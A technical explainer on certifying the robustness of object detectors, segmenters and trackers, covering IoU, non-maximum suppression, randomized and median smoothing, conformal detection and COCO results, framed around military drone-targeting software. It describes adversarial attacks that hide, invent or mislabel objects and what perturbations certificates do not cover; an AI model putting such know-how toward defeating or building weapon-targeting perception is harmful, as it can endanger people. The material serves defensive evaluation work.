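# Certified robustness for object detection, segmentation and tracking models

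## What detectors, segmenters and trackers produce, and what a certificate is

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a model's input within a stated limit can alter the output by more than a stated amount. Researchers developed most of these proofs for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Military perception software usually does more than this, finding the objects in a scene, marking where they are and following them over time.

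In Ukraine, for example, the Ministry of Defence counted more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision in use against enemy targets (*Smart weapons*, August 2026). A ministry platform called Avengers Labs finds 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. Other software locks a drone onto a target during the approach and keeps the lock even after jamming cuts the link to the operator, who makes the final decision on what to strike. Part of the input to these models comes from an opponent who wants them to fail. Russian forces have begun to paint vehicles in high-contrast zebra stripes, which experts describe as an attempt to confuse the vision models, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026).

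### Three kinds of output

An object detector takes an image and returns a list. Each entry holds a box, a class label such as "truck", and an objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the first work to certify a detector, represents the box by the coordinates of two opposite corners, $(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$. The list has no natural order and no fixed length, since an image of an empty field should give no entries and an image of a convoy might give thirty.

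A segmenter labels every pixel, so its output for a 1,000 by 1,000 image is a million labels in a fixed arrangement. A tracker works on video. In the common detect-then-track design, a detector runs on each frame, and the tracker links the boxes across frames and gives each object an identity number that should stay the same throughout. The tracker's input therefore includes any errors the detector makes. *TrackFlood* (2026) describes an attack that overloads the tracker with boxes while leaving the detector's running time essentially unchanged.

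### One detector, step by step

The standard measure of how closely two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one of them 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and jointly cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. The same shift lowers IoU much more for small objects. Shifting a 100-pixel box by 10 pixels gives an IoU of 0.82, but shifting a 20-pixel box, a plausible size for a vehicle seen from high up, by the same amount gives 0.33.

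A detector first predicts far more boxes than there are objects in the image. The original YOLO, an early one-stage detector described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Recent YOLO models evaluate 8,400 positions on a 640 by 640 image, using grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells.

In an image of two trucks, for example, four of those 8,400 candidates might be boxes A, B, C and D. Box A is on the first truck and has a score of 0.90. Box B is on the same truck, 20 pixels to the right of box A, and has a score of 0.75. Box C is on the second truck with a score of 0.60, and box D is on a bush with a score of 0.08.

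1. The detector discards every candidate whose score is below a threshold, say 0.25. D goes.
2. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then takes the highest-scoring box that remains, A, and moves it to the output.
3. It deletes every other box that overlaps A by more than a second threshold. Chiang and colleagues set this at an IoU of 0.4. B overlaps A at 0.67, so B goes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on what is left. C moves to the output, nothing remains, and the loop stops with two boxes for two trucks.

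Engineers wrote these rules by hand, and small changes in the scores can change the output abruptly. If A's score falls to 0.74, B ranks first and the reported box moves 20 pixels. If C's score falls below 0.25, the second truck drops out of the output.

Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, applies NMS to a first round of proposed regions, then classifies and refines the remaining ones. Several newer models don't use NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 learn to give one box per object, and RT-DETR always outputs 300 predictions. These models still use a score threshold to filter predictions, but a proof about them doesn't have to handle the awkward NMS step.

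Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance on a test set in one number. An evaluator matches each detection to at most one real object and counts it as correct if their IoU exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose there are two real trucks and three detections, with scores of 0.9 (correct), 0.8 (wrong) and 0.6 (correct). Keeping only the first detection gives a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.5, while keeping all three gives a precision of 2/3 at a recall of 1. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the COCO benchmark's procedure, which takes 101 recall levels from 0 to 1, finds the highest precision at that recall or above for each level, and averages the results. The AP in this example is about 0.83. COCO's headline score also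 averages over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and over object classes, so two AP figures are comparable only if the thresholds match.

Segmentation is usually scored by mean IoU, which computes the IoU of the predicted and true pixel sets for each class and averages over the classes. Suppose a 100-pixel image has 20 vehicle pixels, and a model labels 20 pixels as vehicle, 15 of them correctly. The vehicle IoU is 15/25 = 0.60, the background IoU is 75/85 = 0.88, and the mean is 0.74. The model labelled 90% of all pixels correctly but missed 5 of the 20 vehicle pixels.

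### Surviving attacks versus having a proof

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a model's answer. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, require that the altered image $x'$ lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$ and that the model $f$ give $f(x') \neq f(x)$.

The distance depends on the measure. The l2 size of a change is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes:

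$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}$$

The l-infinity size is the largest single pixel change, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. Papers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. On that scale, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an l2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Changing every colour value of a 640 by 640 image by 8 levels gives an l-infinity size of only 0.03 but an l2 size of about 35. A claim of "robustness at 0.5" is therefore meaningless unless it names the measure. Zebra paint is large by either measure, and a certificate against it would need a different perturbation set, which is the set of all input changes that a certificate covers.

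The common way to test robustness is to run known attacks, but their failure shows only that those attacks found nothing. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed robust in such tests. A certificate instead provides what *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls a formal implication: if a point is certified, the prediction is constant across the whole perturbation set. The guarantee therefore covers every attack that stays within that set, including attacks not yet invented.

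Most certification methods are conservative, meaning they either prove the property or reach no conclusion. A failure to certify is therefore weak evidence that the property does not hold, since the model may be stable and the method too imprecise to prove it.

A certificate also does not show that the answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. A wrong answer can therefore have a certificate, even if an attacker has already induced it. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input, which is useless even though every point gets a certificate. The equivalent for detection is a model that returns an empty list for every image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the answer is both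 correct and certified. Measuring it requires labelled images, which an operator watching live video does not have.

### Randomized smoothing for a classifier

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that comes with a certificate. Take the original network, the base model $f$. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, run $f$, write down the label, and repeat many times with fresh noise. The smoothed model $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give:

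$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Cohen and colleagues proved that if $f$ gives the top label with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$, then $g$ keeps its answer under every change of l2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function (CDF). A share $p$ of a bell curve lies below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above its mean. Since $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$, substituting that value gives the simpler form $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The radius grows slowly as $p_A$ rises, reaching 0.58 at $p_A = 0.99$ and 0.77 at $p_A = 0.999$.

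The proof finds the worst possible base model. When an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies shifts too but overlaps the old one. Among all classifiers that give the top label with probability $p_A$ on the old cloud, the one that gives it least often on the new cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its probability of giving the top label falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. In the example, a shift of 0.2 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.68, which is still a majority. A shift of 0.32 lowers it to 0.5, where the guarantee ends. The base model could be this classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

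The method estimates $p_A$ by sampling because it can't be computed exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence bound on its probability, with a 0.001 chance that the resulting certificate is wrong. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. At $\sigma = 0.25$, if 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.316, close to the 0.32 that $p_A = 0.9$ would give. With 900 out of 1,000, the radius is only about 0.28. Sampling also limits the largest radius that can be certified, which is about 0.95 even if all 100,000 copies agree.

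In those 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, a model that classified 67% of test images correctly with no attacker present was both correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49% of them. At radius 3.0, the certified figure was 12%, and the noise needed to reach it lowered the model's ordinary accuracy to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Hardware has improved since, but the number of samples per image hasn't fallen much. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still puts it in the tens or hundreds of thousands. At 30 frames a second, 100,000 samples per frame would require three million forward passes (runs of the network) for each second of video.

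Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With a hundred copies it took 0.15 seconds, though the model abstained on 12% of images. Cohen and colleagues also concede that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can make the model abstain often. That might be a nuisance in a photo classifier, but a system meant to report vehicles can miss one by abstaining.

### Why this does not carry over to detection

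The theorem applies to a vote over a single label, but a detector has many outputs. One option is to treat the whole list as one label and measure how often the noisy copies agree on all of it. Suppose an image holds ten vehicles and the detector finds each in 95% of noisy copies, independently of the others. Each vehicle alone would have a certified radius of 0.41. All ten appear together in only 60% of copies, which reduces the radius to 0.06. With twenty vehicles there is no majority, so there is no certificate. Certifying each output separately avoids this, but every extra certificate adds a chance of error. These chances accumulate most in segmentation, which has a million labels per image, although those labels are discrete and stay in a fixed order.

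Box coordinates are continuous. A predicted box edge might be at 412.3 pixels for one noisy copy of the image and 412.6 for the next, so no value wins a majority vote. Chiang and colleagues show that averaging the coordinates works poorly because the provable bound on an average depends on the full range that the output could take. For example, if an edge could lie anywhere from 0 to 640 and averages 320, then with $\sigma = 0.25$ and an image change of l2 size 0.32, the bound guarantees only that the average stays between 64 and 576. They use the median instead, which extreme values barely affect.

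The number of objects also varies. One copy yields three boxes and the next yields four in a different order, and the output doesn't indicate that the second box in one list is the same truck as the third box in the other. The boxes must be paired before any statistics can be computed, and a bad pairing makes a stable detector look unstable.

Thresholding and NMS add to the disagreement, because a truck whose score is near the threshold will appear in some copies and not in others. The smoothing theorem still holds, since smoothing can treat both steps as part of the black box. They are harder to handle in bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through a network layer by layer to get guaranteed ranges for its outputs. NMS is a loop that sorts boxes and deletes some of them, not a network layer, so a guarantee on the final list requires a separate analysis of what that loop can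 do to a range of scores and coordinates.

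## Stating what must not happen, and under which changes

A certificate for a classifier proves that the label stays the same. A detector has no single equivalent property, so whoever commissions a certificate has to decide what counts as a failure. For the same radius, one certificate might prove only that a truck is still detected, even if its box moves, while another might prove that the box moves by no more than a few pixels.

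### Four ways a detector can fail

Two papers together describe four failures of an object detector: it can miss a real object, report one that does not exist, give an object the wrong label, or put its box in the wrong place. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, built a separate attack for each of the first three, called vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling. The mislabelling attack keeps the boxes in place but changes the class, for instance from stop sign to umbrella. Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024), who work on proofs instead of attacks, include the fourth, mislocalization, in *Formal Verification of Object Detection*. Attackers can also slow a detector down, but a certificate about outputs does not cover running time.

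Existing certificates cover different parts of this list. The certificate from Chiang and colleagues limits how far each box can move, checks that its label cannot change, and counts a box as a failure if a permitted change could make it disappear. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies only that the detector still finds a given object, with the right label, when an attacker adds a patch (a confined image region that the attacker may change without limit). It scores a detection by intersection over area (IoA), the share of the true box that the predicted box covers, and by default any overlap is enough. A 10 by 10 box on one corner of a 100 by 100 truck therefore passes, and so does a box the size of the whole image, though both would fail an IoU threshold of 0.5. This criterion is reasonable if the aim is to make a car brake for a pedestrian, but much less so if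 a later component steers towards the middle of the box.

Ruling out invented objects requires a separate proof that covers many more candidate boxes. Proving that a truck cannot disappear takes only one candidate box on the truck whose score stays above the threshold, while proving that nothing new can appear means checking every other candidate. In a YOLO model with 8,400 positions, more than 8,000 candidates must score below the threshold, or be suppressed by an existing box in NMS, under every permitted change. The proof can fail if the bound on even one of them is too loose.

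The two goals also conflict over the score threshold, because lowering it makes disappearance easier to rule out and invention harder. A detector that covers every image in boxes would do perfectly on a certificate against disappearance, since it can never lose an object. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) measured this trade-off with no attacker present. Keeping the share of missed objects within 20% on night-time driving images led to between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

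Chiang and colleagues limit the number of invented objects only indirectly. Their certified precision uses an upper bound on how many boxes the detector could report under attack, which limits the number of false boxes but doesn't rule out any particular one. If two trucks have certificates and the detector could report up to five boxes, the certified precision is 0.4. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for driving cameras, covers only attacks that hide objects. Fake objects need additional mechanisms, such as checking that a reported object exists. For software that cues strikes, an invented vehicle may well be the worse error, and "certified detection" does not necessarily cover it.

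### Comparing with the truth or with the clean output

A certificate can compare the attacked output with the real object or with the model's output on the unaltered image. Chiang and colleagues use the real object, as do Xiang and colleagues. Live video has no labels, so only the model's own output is available. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, allow either. Their definitions use the ground truth, but they note that one could instead require, for example, that accuracy stay at least half of what it was on the unaltered image.

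Agreement with the clean output shows only stability, but if the clean box's accuracy is known, it also limits how far an attacked box can be from the true one, because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose the clean box has an IoU of 0.9 with the true box, and a certificate guarantees that any attacked box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the clean box. The attacked box then has an IoU of at least 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6 with the true box. The 0.7 is proven, but for live video the 0.9 is an assumption based on earlier tests, so the 0.6 is guaranteed only if that assumption holds.

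### One object, one image or a test set

The share of images in which every object is certified can be much lower than the share of objects that are certified. If 90% of objects are certified and each image holds ten objects, only about 35% of images have all ten certified, assuming that objects are independent of one another.

The chance of error grows with the number of bounds. Chiang and colleagues estimate their bounds by sampling and set each one to hold with 99.999% confidence. They treat the label as a fifth coordinate, so each box needs ten bounds, a lower and an upper one per coordinate. An image with ten boxes needs 100 bounds, and the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 0.1%. Over 5,000 such images, the expected number of wrong bounds can reach five. That is tolerable for most purposes, but the 99.999% confidence applies to each bound, not to the whole test.

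Certified AP and certified recall, the share of real objects that have a certificate, are test-set scores. They help compare models but guarantee nothing about a particular new frame. An average miss rate also depends on whether it is taken over objects or images. Suppose a detector misses the only truck in one image and finds all 19 trucks in another. Its miss rate is 5% averaged over objects and 50% averaged over images. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, average over images, partly because this lets them account for interactions between objects in the same scene.

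### Two questions about the score

Massena and colleagues point out that a requirement can fix either the attack or the performance. Given an attack budget, how bad can the score get? Or, given a score that counts as failure, what budget does an attacker need to reach it? Write $h$ for any score where higher is better, such as the IoU of one box or the recall on one image. The worst score for a budget $\epsilon$ is

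$$h_\epsilon(x,y) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} h\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

and the budget needed to push the score below a threshold $\gamma$ is

$$R_\gamma(x,y) = \inf\{\epsilon : h(f(x+\delta), y) < \gamma \text{ for some } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\}$$

Nobody can compute either value exactly for a realistic network, so a certificate gives a lower bound on one of them.

Suppose an image contains ten vehicles whose certified radii against disappearance are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. With a budget of 0.36, an attacker might remove the three vehicles with radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so recall is guaranteed to be at least 70%. To push recall below 50%, the attacker must remove six vehicles, which requires a budget of at least 0.6. This count is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can use the full budget on every vehicle at once. Massena and colleagues avoid this assumption for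 segmentation by deducting from the budget for each pixel changed, which turns the calculation into a knapsack problem.

Most attacks and certified defences address the first question, according to Massena and colleagues. The second is often closer to what a military user needs, because the user usually knows what performance is acceptable but has only a vague idea of the opponent's budget.

### Worst-case IoU for one box

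For a displaced box, the score is IoU with the true box. Chiang and colleagues calculate its lowest possible value in three steps:

1. Find a guaranteed lower and upper bound for each of the four box coordinates.
2. Form every box that uses one of the two bounds for each coordinate. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of these corner boxes.
3. Compute the IoU of each with the true box and take the smallest.

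The box counts as certifiably correct if its worst-case IoU exceeds 0.5. If the bounds are so wide that the left side could pass the right side, or the top could pass the bottom, the worst-case IoU is zero.

Checking 16 boxes is enough to find the lowest IoU, even though infinitely many boxes lie between the bounds. If three sides are fixed and the fourth moves, IoU rises until that side lines up with the true one and falls after that, so its lowest value over any range is at one end of the range. The same is true for each side, so the lowest IoU occurs at one of the 16 boxes that have every side at its upper or lower bound.

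Suppose the predicted box matches a 100 by 100 pixel truck exactly, and each side may move by up to 10 pixels. Moving every side outwards gives an IoU of 0.69, and shifting the whole box diagonally gives 0.68. The worst case is moving every side inwards, which leaves an 80 by 80 box and an IoU of 0.64. If each side may move 15 pixels, the box can shrink to 70 by 70, and its IoU of 0.49 fails a 0.5 threshold. For a 20 by 20 pixel target, moving each side inwards by 3 pixels also gives 0.49. A perfectly placed square box can therefore fall below the threshold once each side can move by about 15% of the box's width.

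A shifted box can have a lower IoU than a fully shrunken one. If the prediction starts 5 pixels too far to the right and each side can move up to 10 pixels, the worst box is shifted another 10 pixels right and shrunk vertically. Its IoU is 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the fully shrunken box. The calculation assumes that an attacker can push all four sides to their limits with a single change to the image. That may be impossible, in which case the true worst-case IoU is higher than the certified one.

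### What an l2 budget allows

The perturbation set needs to be defined as carefully as the failure. Xiang and colleagues note that nobody can certify against an attack of unknown or unlimited extent, so every certificate applies only to a specified set of perturbations. The number that describes this set can be hard to picture.

Chiang and colleagues certify against changes with an l2 norm below 0.36. A 416 by 416 colour image, a common input size for YOLOv3, has 519,168 values. A change of that size spread evenly over the image alters each value by 0.36/√519,168 ≈ 0.0005 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about an eighth of one of the 256 grey levels. If the change is confined to a 50 by 50 pixel region, it alters each value there by about one grey level. An attacker who edits a stored image can only change values by whole levels, and could alter at most about 8,400 values by one level each, 1.6%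 of the total.

The changes people worry about in the field are much larger. The sizes below come from simple calculations for the same 416 by 416 image.

| Change | l2 size | Multiple of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding every value to a whole grey level | 0.8 | 2 |
| A 5 by 5 pixel sticker that changes values by 100 levels | 3.4 | 9 |
| New paint on a 20 by 20 pixel vehicle, 50 levels | 6.8 | 19 |
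| A camouflage net over a 50 by 50 pixel vehicle, 50 levels | 17 | 47 |
| Haze that brightens the whole image by 10 levels | 28 | 78 |

So a certificate at 0.36 covers faint tampering with the digital image, for example by someone with access to the video feed. Such a person would often have little reason to stop at one grey level, unless a human is also watching. The certificate does not cover camouflage, stickers or weather. The detector might handle all of them well, but the proof provides no evidence that it does.

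The same budget, spread evenly, also changes each pixel less on a larger image. At 640 by 640 pixels, a budget of 0.36 changes each pixel by only a twelfth of a grey level. A radius therefore needs to be reported with the image size and the pixel scale.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Once the perturbation set is fixed, the strongest possible guarantee holds with certainty for every change in it. Bound propagation can provide this, and so can networks with a known Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. The main difficulty is scaling these methods to large networks. Massena and colleagues report that even the leading verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defences for detection as still at an early stage.

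Randomized smoothing also covers every change in the set, but its certificates have a small probability of being wrong because they rely on sampling. A failure probability of 0.001 means that up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong. If a certificate is valid, no attack within the set succeeds against it.

Probabilistic robustness is a much weaker guarantee with a confusingly similar name. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines it as the share of random changes, drawn from a stated distribution around the input, that leave the model's output the same. Zhao adds that randomized smoothing is not a form of probabilistic robustness, even though it uses random noise, because it certifies a radius within which no change can alter the answer.

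A model can have very high probabilistic robustness and still fail under a tiny deliberate change. Suppose a flat boundary separates images where the detector finds a truck from images where it misses it, and the current image lies at an l2 distance of 0.36 from that boundary. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs a change of size 0.36. A random change of l2 size 36, a hundred times larger, is spread over 519,168 dimensions and typically moves the image only about 0.05 towards or away from the boundary. Fewer than one in a trillion such changes would cross it, so a tester could try a million, see no failures, and correctly report very high probabilistic robustness.

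Zhao argues that worst-case analysis is often unnecessary in benign environments, where the goal is to keep the failure rate below an acceptable level. This seems right for sensor noise or vibration, if the random distribution resembles the real disturbance. A low failure rate under random changes doesn't help against an opponent who chooses the change.

### Conformal object detection

Conformal methods provide the fourth kind of guarantee, an error rate that holds on average over data similar to a labelled calibration set, with no attacker. They need no knowledge of how the network works and add almost nothing to the running time. Taylor and colleagues use a basic version to set a detector's score threshold. They run the detector on $n$ calibration images and, for each possible threshold $\tau$, compute $\hat R(\tau)$, the average share of objects missed per image. They then take the highest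 threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate. The extra $1/(n+1)$ allows for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the next image. With $\alpha$ = 20% and 500 calibration images, the observed miss rate may be at most 19.8%. With 50 images it may be at most 18.4%.

Andéol and colleagues extend this to detection as a whole by calibrating a score threshold, a margin around each box and a set of possible labels for each object. Other versions calibrate each side of the box separately. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) split the permitted error equally among the four coordinates, so 90% coverage for a box requires 97.5% for each coordinate.

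The average is over both the test images and the possible calibration sets. Andéol and colleagues stress that there is no guarantee for each individual image, and that one is impossible without further assumptions. The guarantee also depends on the error measure. One of their versions counts an image as an error if the detector reports fewer boxes than there are real objects. With a 2% target, the calibrated threshold left about 26 boxes per image on COCO. This measure ignores where the boxes are, so a box on a bush can offset a missed truck, and it sets no upper limit on false alarms. Taylor and colleagues point out that methods that calibrate only on matched detections ignore missed objects altogether.

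The assumption that new data resemble the calibration data is also easy to break. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold for a 20% miss rate on clear days, and the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. In another dataset, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% in fog, while separate thresholds for each condition kept the rate just under 20%. Separate calibration therefore works, but only if someone has collected labelled images of each condition and the system can recognise it.

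An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that imperceptible changes to the test images can drastically reduce coverage. Robust variants restore the guarantee for every change within a stated l2 radius, but their prediction sets are more conservative. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) instead attack the calibration data, and find that a suitable attack strength keeps coverage close to its target over a range of test-time attacks. Both approaches again need a perturbation budget, and their guarantees still hold only on average over images.

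## Certifying a detector by smoothing

Chiang and colleagues' method, median smoothing, works with any detector and needs no retraining, because it treats the whole pipeline, including NMS, as a black box that turns images into boxes. However, the certificate applies to a modified detector that runs the original one thousands of times per image, a point Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*. Someone who certifies the smoothed version of a YOLO model and then deploys the plain model has no certificate for the deployed model.

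### Why percentiles work better than averages

Averaging a box edge over the noisy copies gives a weak guarantee because the bound depends on the full range of possible positions. If the position always lies between $l$ and $u$ and averages $g(x)$, the best general bound on that average under a change $\delta$ is

$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\eta - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; g(x+\delta) \;\le\; l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\eta + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \eta = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\right)$$

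This formula uses only the average and the range of possible values. If the detector puts a truck's left edge within a pixel of 320 in every noisy copy of an image 640 pixels wide, the bound is just as wide as if it put the edge at 0 in half the copies and at 640 in the other half. The bound is also tighter near the sides of the image than in the middle, regardless of how stable the detector is. And if the detector finds one truck in half the copies and its neighbour in the other half, the average box lies between them, possibly on empty ground.

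Percentiles avoid these problems. Let $h_p(x)$ be the value that a share $p$ of the noisy outputs do not exceed, so that $h_{0.5}$ is the median. Chiang and colleagues' lemma is that for every change $\delta$ of l2 size below $\epsilon$,

$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \;\le\; h_p(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

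The left and right sides depend only on the clean image, so we can estimate them by sampling without knowing the attack. For the median, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.36$, the ratio $\epsilon/\sigma$ is 1.44, so the median under attack must lie between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the clean image's noisy outputs.

The proof reduces the problem to a yes-or-no question, to which the classifier theorem applies. Let $t$ be the 92.5th percentile of the edge's position across noisy copies of the clean image, so that the edge is at or below $t$ in 92.5% of copies. A change of l2 size 0.36 can lower that share, but by the worst-case argument for classifiers it cannot fall below $\Phi(1.44 - 1.44) = 0.5$. The edge is therefore at or below $t$ in at least half of the attacked image's noisy copies, so its median position is also at or below $t$. The lower bound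 follows in the same way.

The result depends on how closely the predictions for the noisy copies agree. If the predicted positions of the left edge follow a bell curve around 412 with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the median can move by at most 4.3 pixels. A small share of outliers has little effect. If the predicted edge is at 0 in 5% of the copies, the lower bound drops only from 407.7 to 406.2. If it is at 0 in 10% of them, the lower bound drops to 0, because the 7.5th percentile is then an outlier.

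### When some copies miss the object

When a copy yields fewer boxes than others, Chiang and colleagues set the missing coordinates to infinity, so that every coordinate has a value in every copy.

The method can certify an object only if it appears in at least 92.5% of the noisy copies, and the allowance for sampling error raises this to about 95%. If a truck appears in only 90% of them, the other 10% contribute infinity to each of its coordinates, so the 92.5th percentile is infinite. A permitted change might therefore make the truck disappear, and the method can't certify it, however closely the 90% agree on its position. If a box appears somewhere in more than about 5% of the copies, the method also has to count it as one that an attacker might be able to invent, even if the smoothed detector doesn't report it on the clean image.

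Computing percentiles over only the copies that detect the truck is unsound, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. An attack can change the share of copies that detect it, so putting the percentage from those copies alone into the usual formula can certify a region in which the answer changes.

Suppose 60% of copies contain a truck box, and 99% of those boxes are in the right place. The filtered percentiles look excellent. But in the worst case, a change of size 0.36 lowers the share of copies with a correct box from 59.4% to 11% and raises the share with a misplaced box from 0.6% to 14%. Most of the remaining boxes are then wrong, so their median is wrong too. Khilji and colleagues prove that filtering is safe if the set of inputs that pass the filter is convex, but there is no reason to expect the set of noisy images on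 which a deep detector's score exceeds a threshold to be convex.

A related shortcut matches each noisy box to the nearest box in the clean output. This fails because the lemma compares one fixed function at two images, and an attack can change the list of boxes to match against, which changes the function. The rule that assigns boxes to places has to be the same for every image.

### The procedure

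In their main experiment, Chiang and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.25$ and 2,000 copies per image. The steps are:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to each copy.
2. Run a denoiser on each copy. They used DnCNN, a convolutional network trained to remove noise of this strength.
3. Run the unmodified detector, with its usual score threshold and NMS.
4. Sort the boxes from each copy into groups by class and by which cell of a 3 by 3 grid contains the box's centre. Within each group, order the boxes by position and assign them to numbered slots. Fill empty slots with infinity.
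5. For each slot and each coordinate, sort the 2,000 values. The middle one is the output, and one value near each end serves as a guaranteed bound.
6. Compute the worst-case IoU with the true box from those bounds, and count the detection as certified if it exceeds 0.5 and the label can't change.

The proof still holds with the denoising in step 2, because the lemma applies to any function of the noisy image, including one that first removes most of the noise. Denoising also makes the detector's outputs on the noisy copies agree more.

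Step 4 is the weak point. Suppose three trucks stand in a row and share a group, and the detector misses the leftmost one in 10% of copies. In those copies the second truck moves into the first slot, the third moves into the second, and the third slot is empty. All three slots are wrong in 10% of copies, so none of the trucks gets a certificate, although the detector found two of them every time.

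Convoys are therefore especially hard to certify. If a group has ten vehicles and the detector misses each in 2% of copies, independently of the others, slot $k$ is right only when the detector finds all of the first $k$ vehicles. This happens in a fraction $0.98^k$ of copies, which is 96% for the second slot and 94% for the third. Only the first two vehicles get a certificate, even though each of the ten would pass alone.

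Finer groups limit the damage but can split one object's detections between groups. If a truck's centre lies almost exactly on a grid line, noise may put it in one cell in half of the copies and in the neighbouring cell in the other half. Neither cell's slot is then filled often enough for a certificate, even if the detector finds the truck in every copy.

### Results on COCO

Chiang and colleagues tested three detectors on 5,000 COCO images, with a budget of 0.36 and an IoU threshold of 0.5. Mask R-CNN is a two-stage detector that also outlines each object.

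| Detector | AP of the original | AP after smoothing, no attacker | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

The two R-CNN models started out slightly better than YOLOv3 but certified much less. Most of the difference was in precision. At one operating point, all three models certified about 11% of real objects, but certified precision was about 30% for YOLOv3 and under 18% for the other two.

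Most of YOLOv3's performance comes from the denoiser and the grouping. In the results below, the boxes in each group are sorted by position.

| Groups | AP with denoiser | Certified AP with denoiser | AP without | Certified AP without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| By class | 29.8% | 3.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| By grid cell | 28.9% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| By both | 32.0% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

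An ordinary detector performs very badly on images with this much noise, and without a denoiser there is little stable output to certify.

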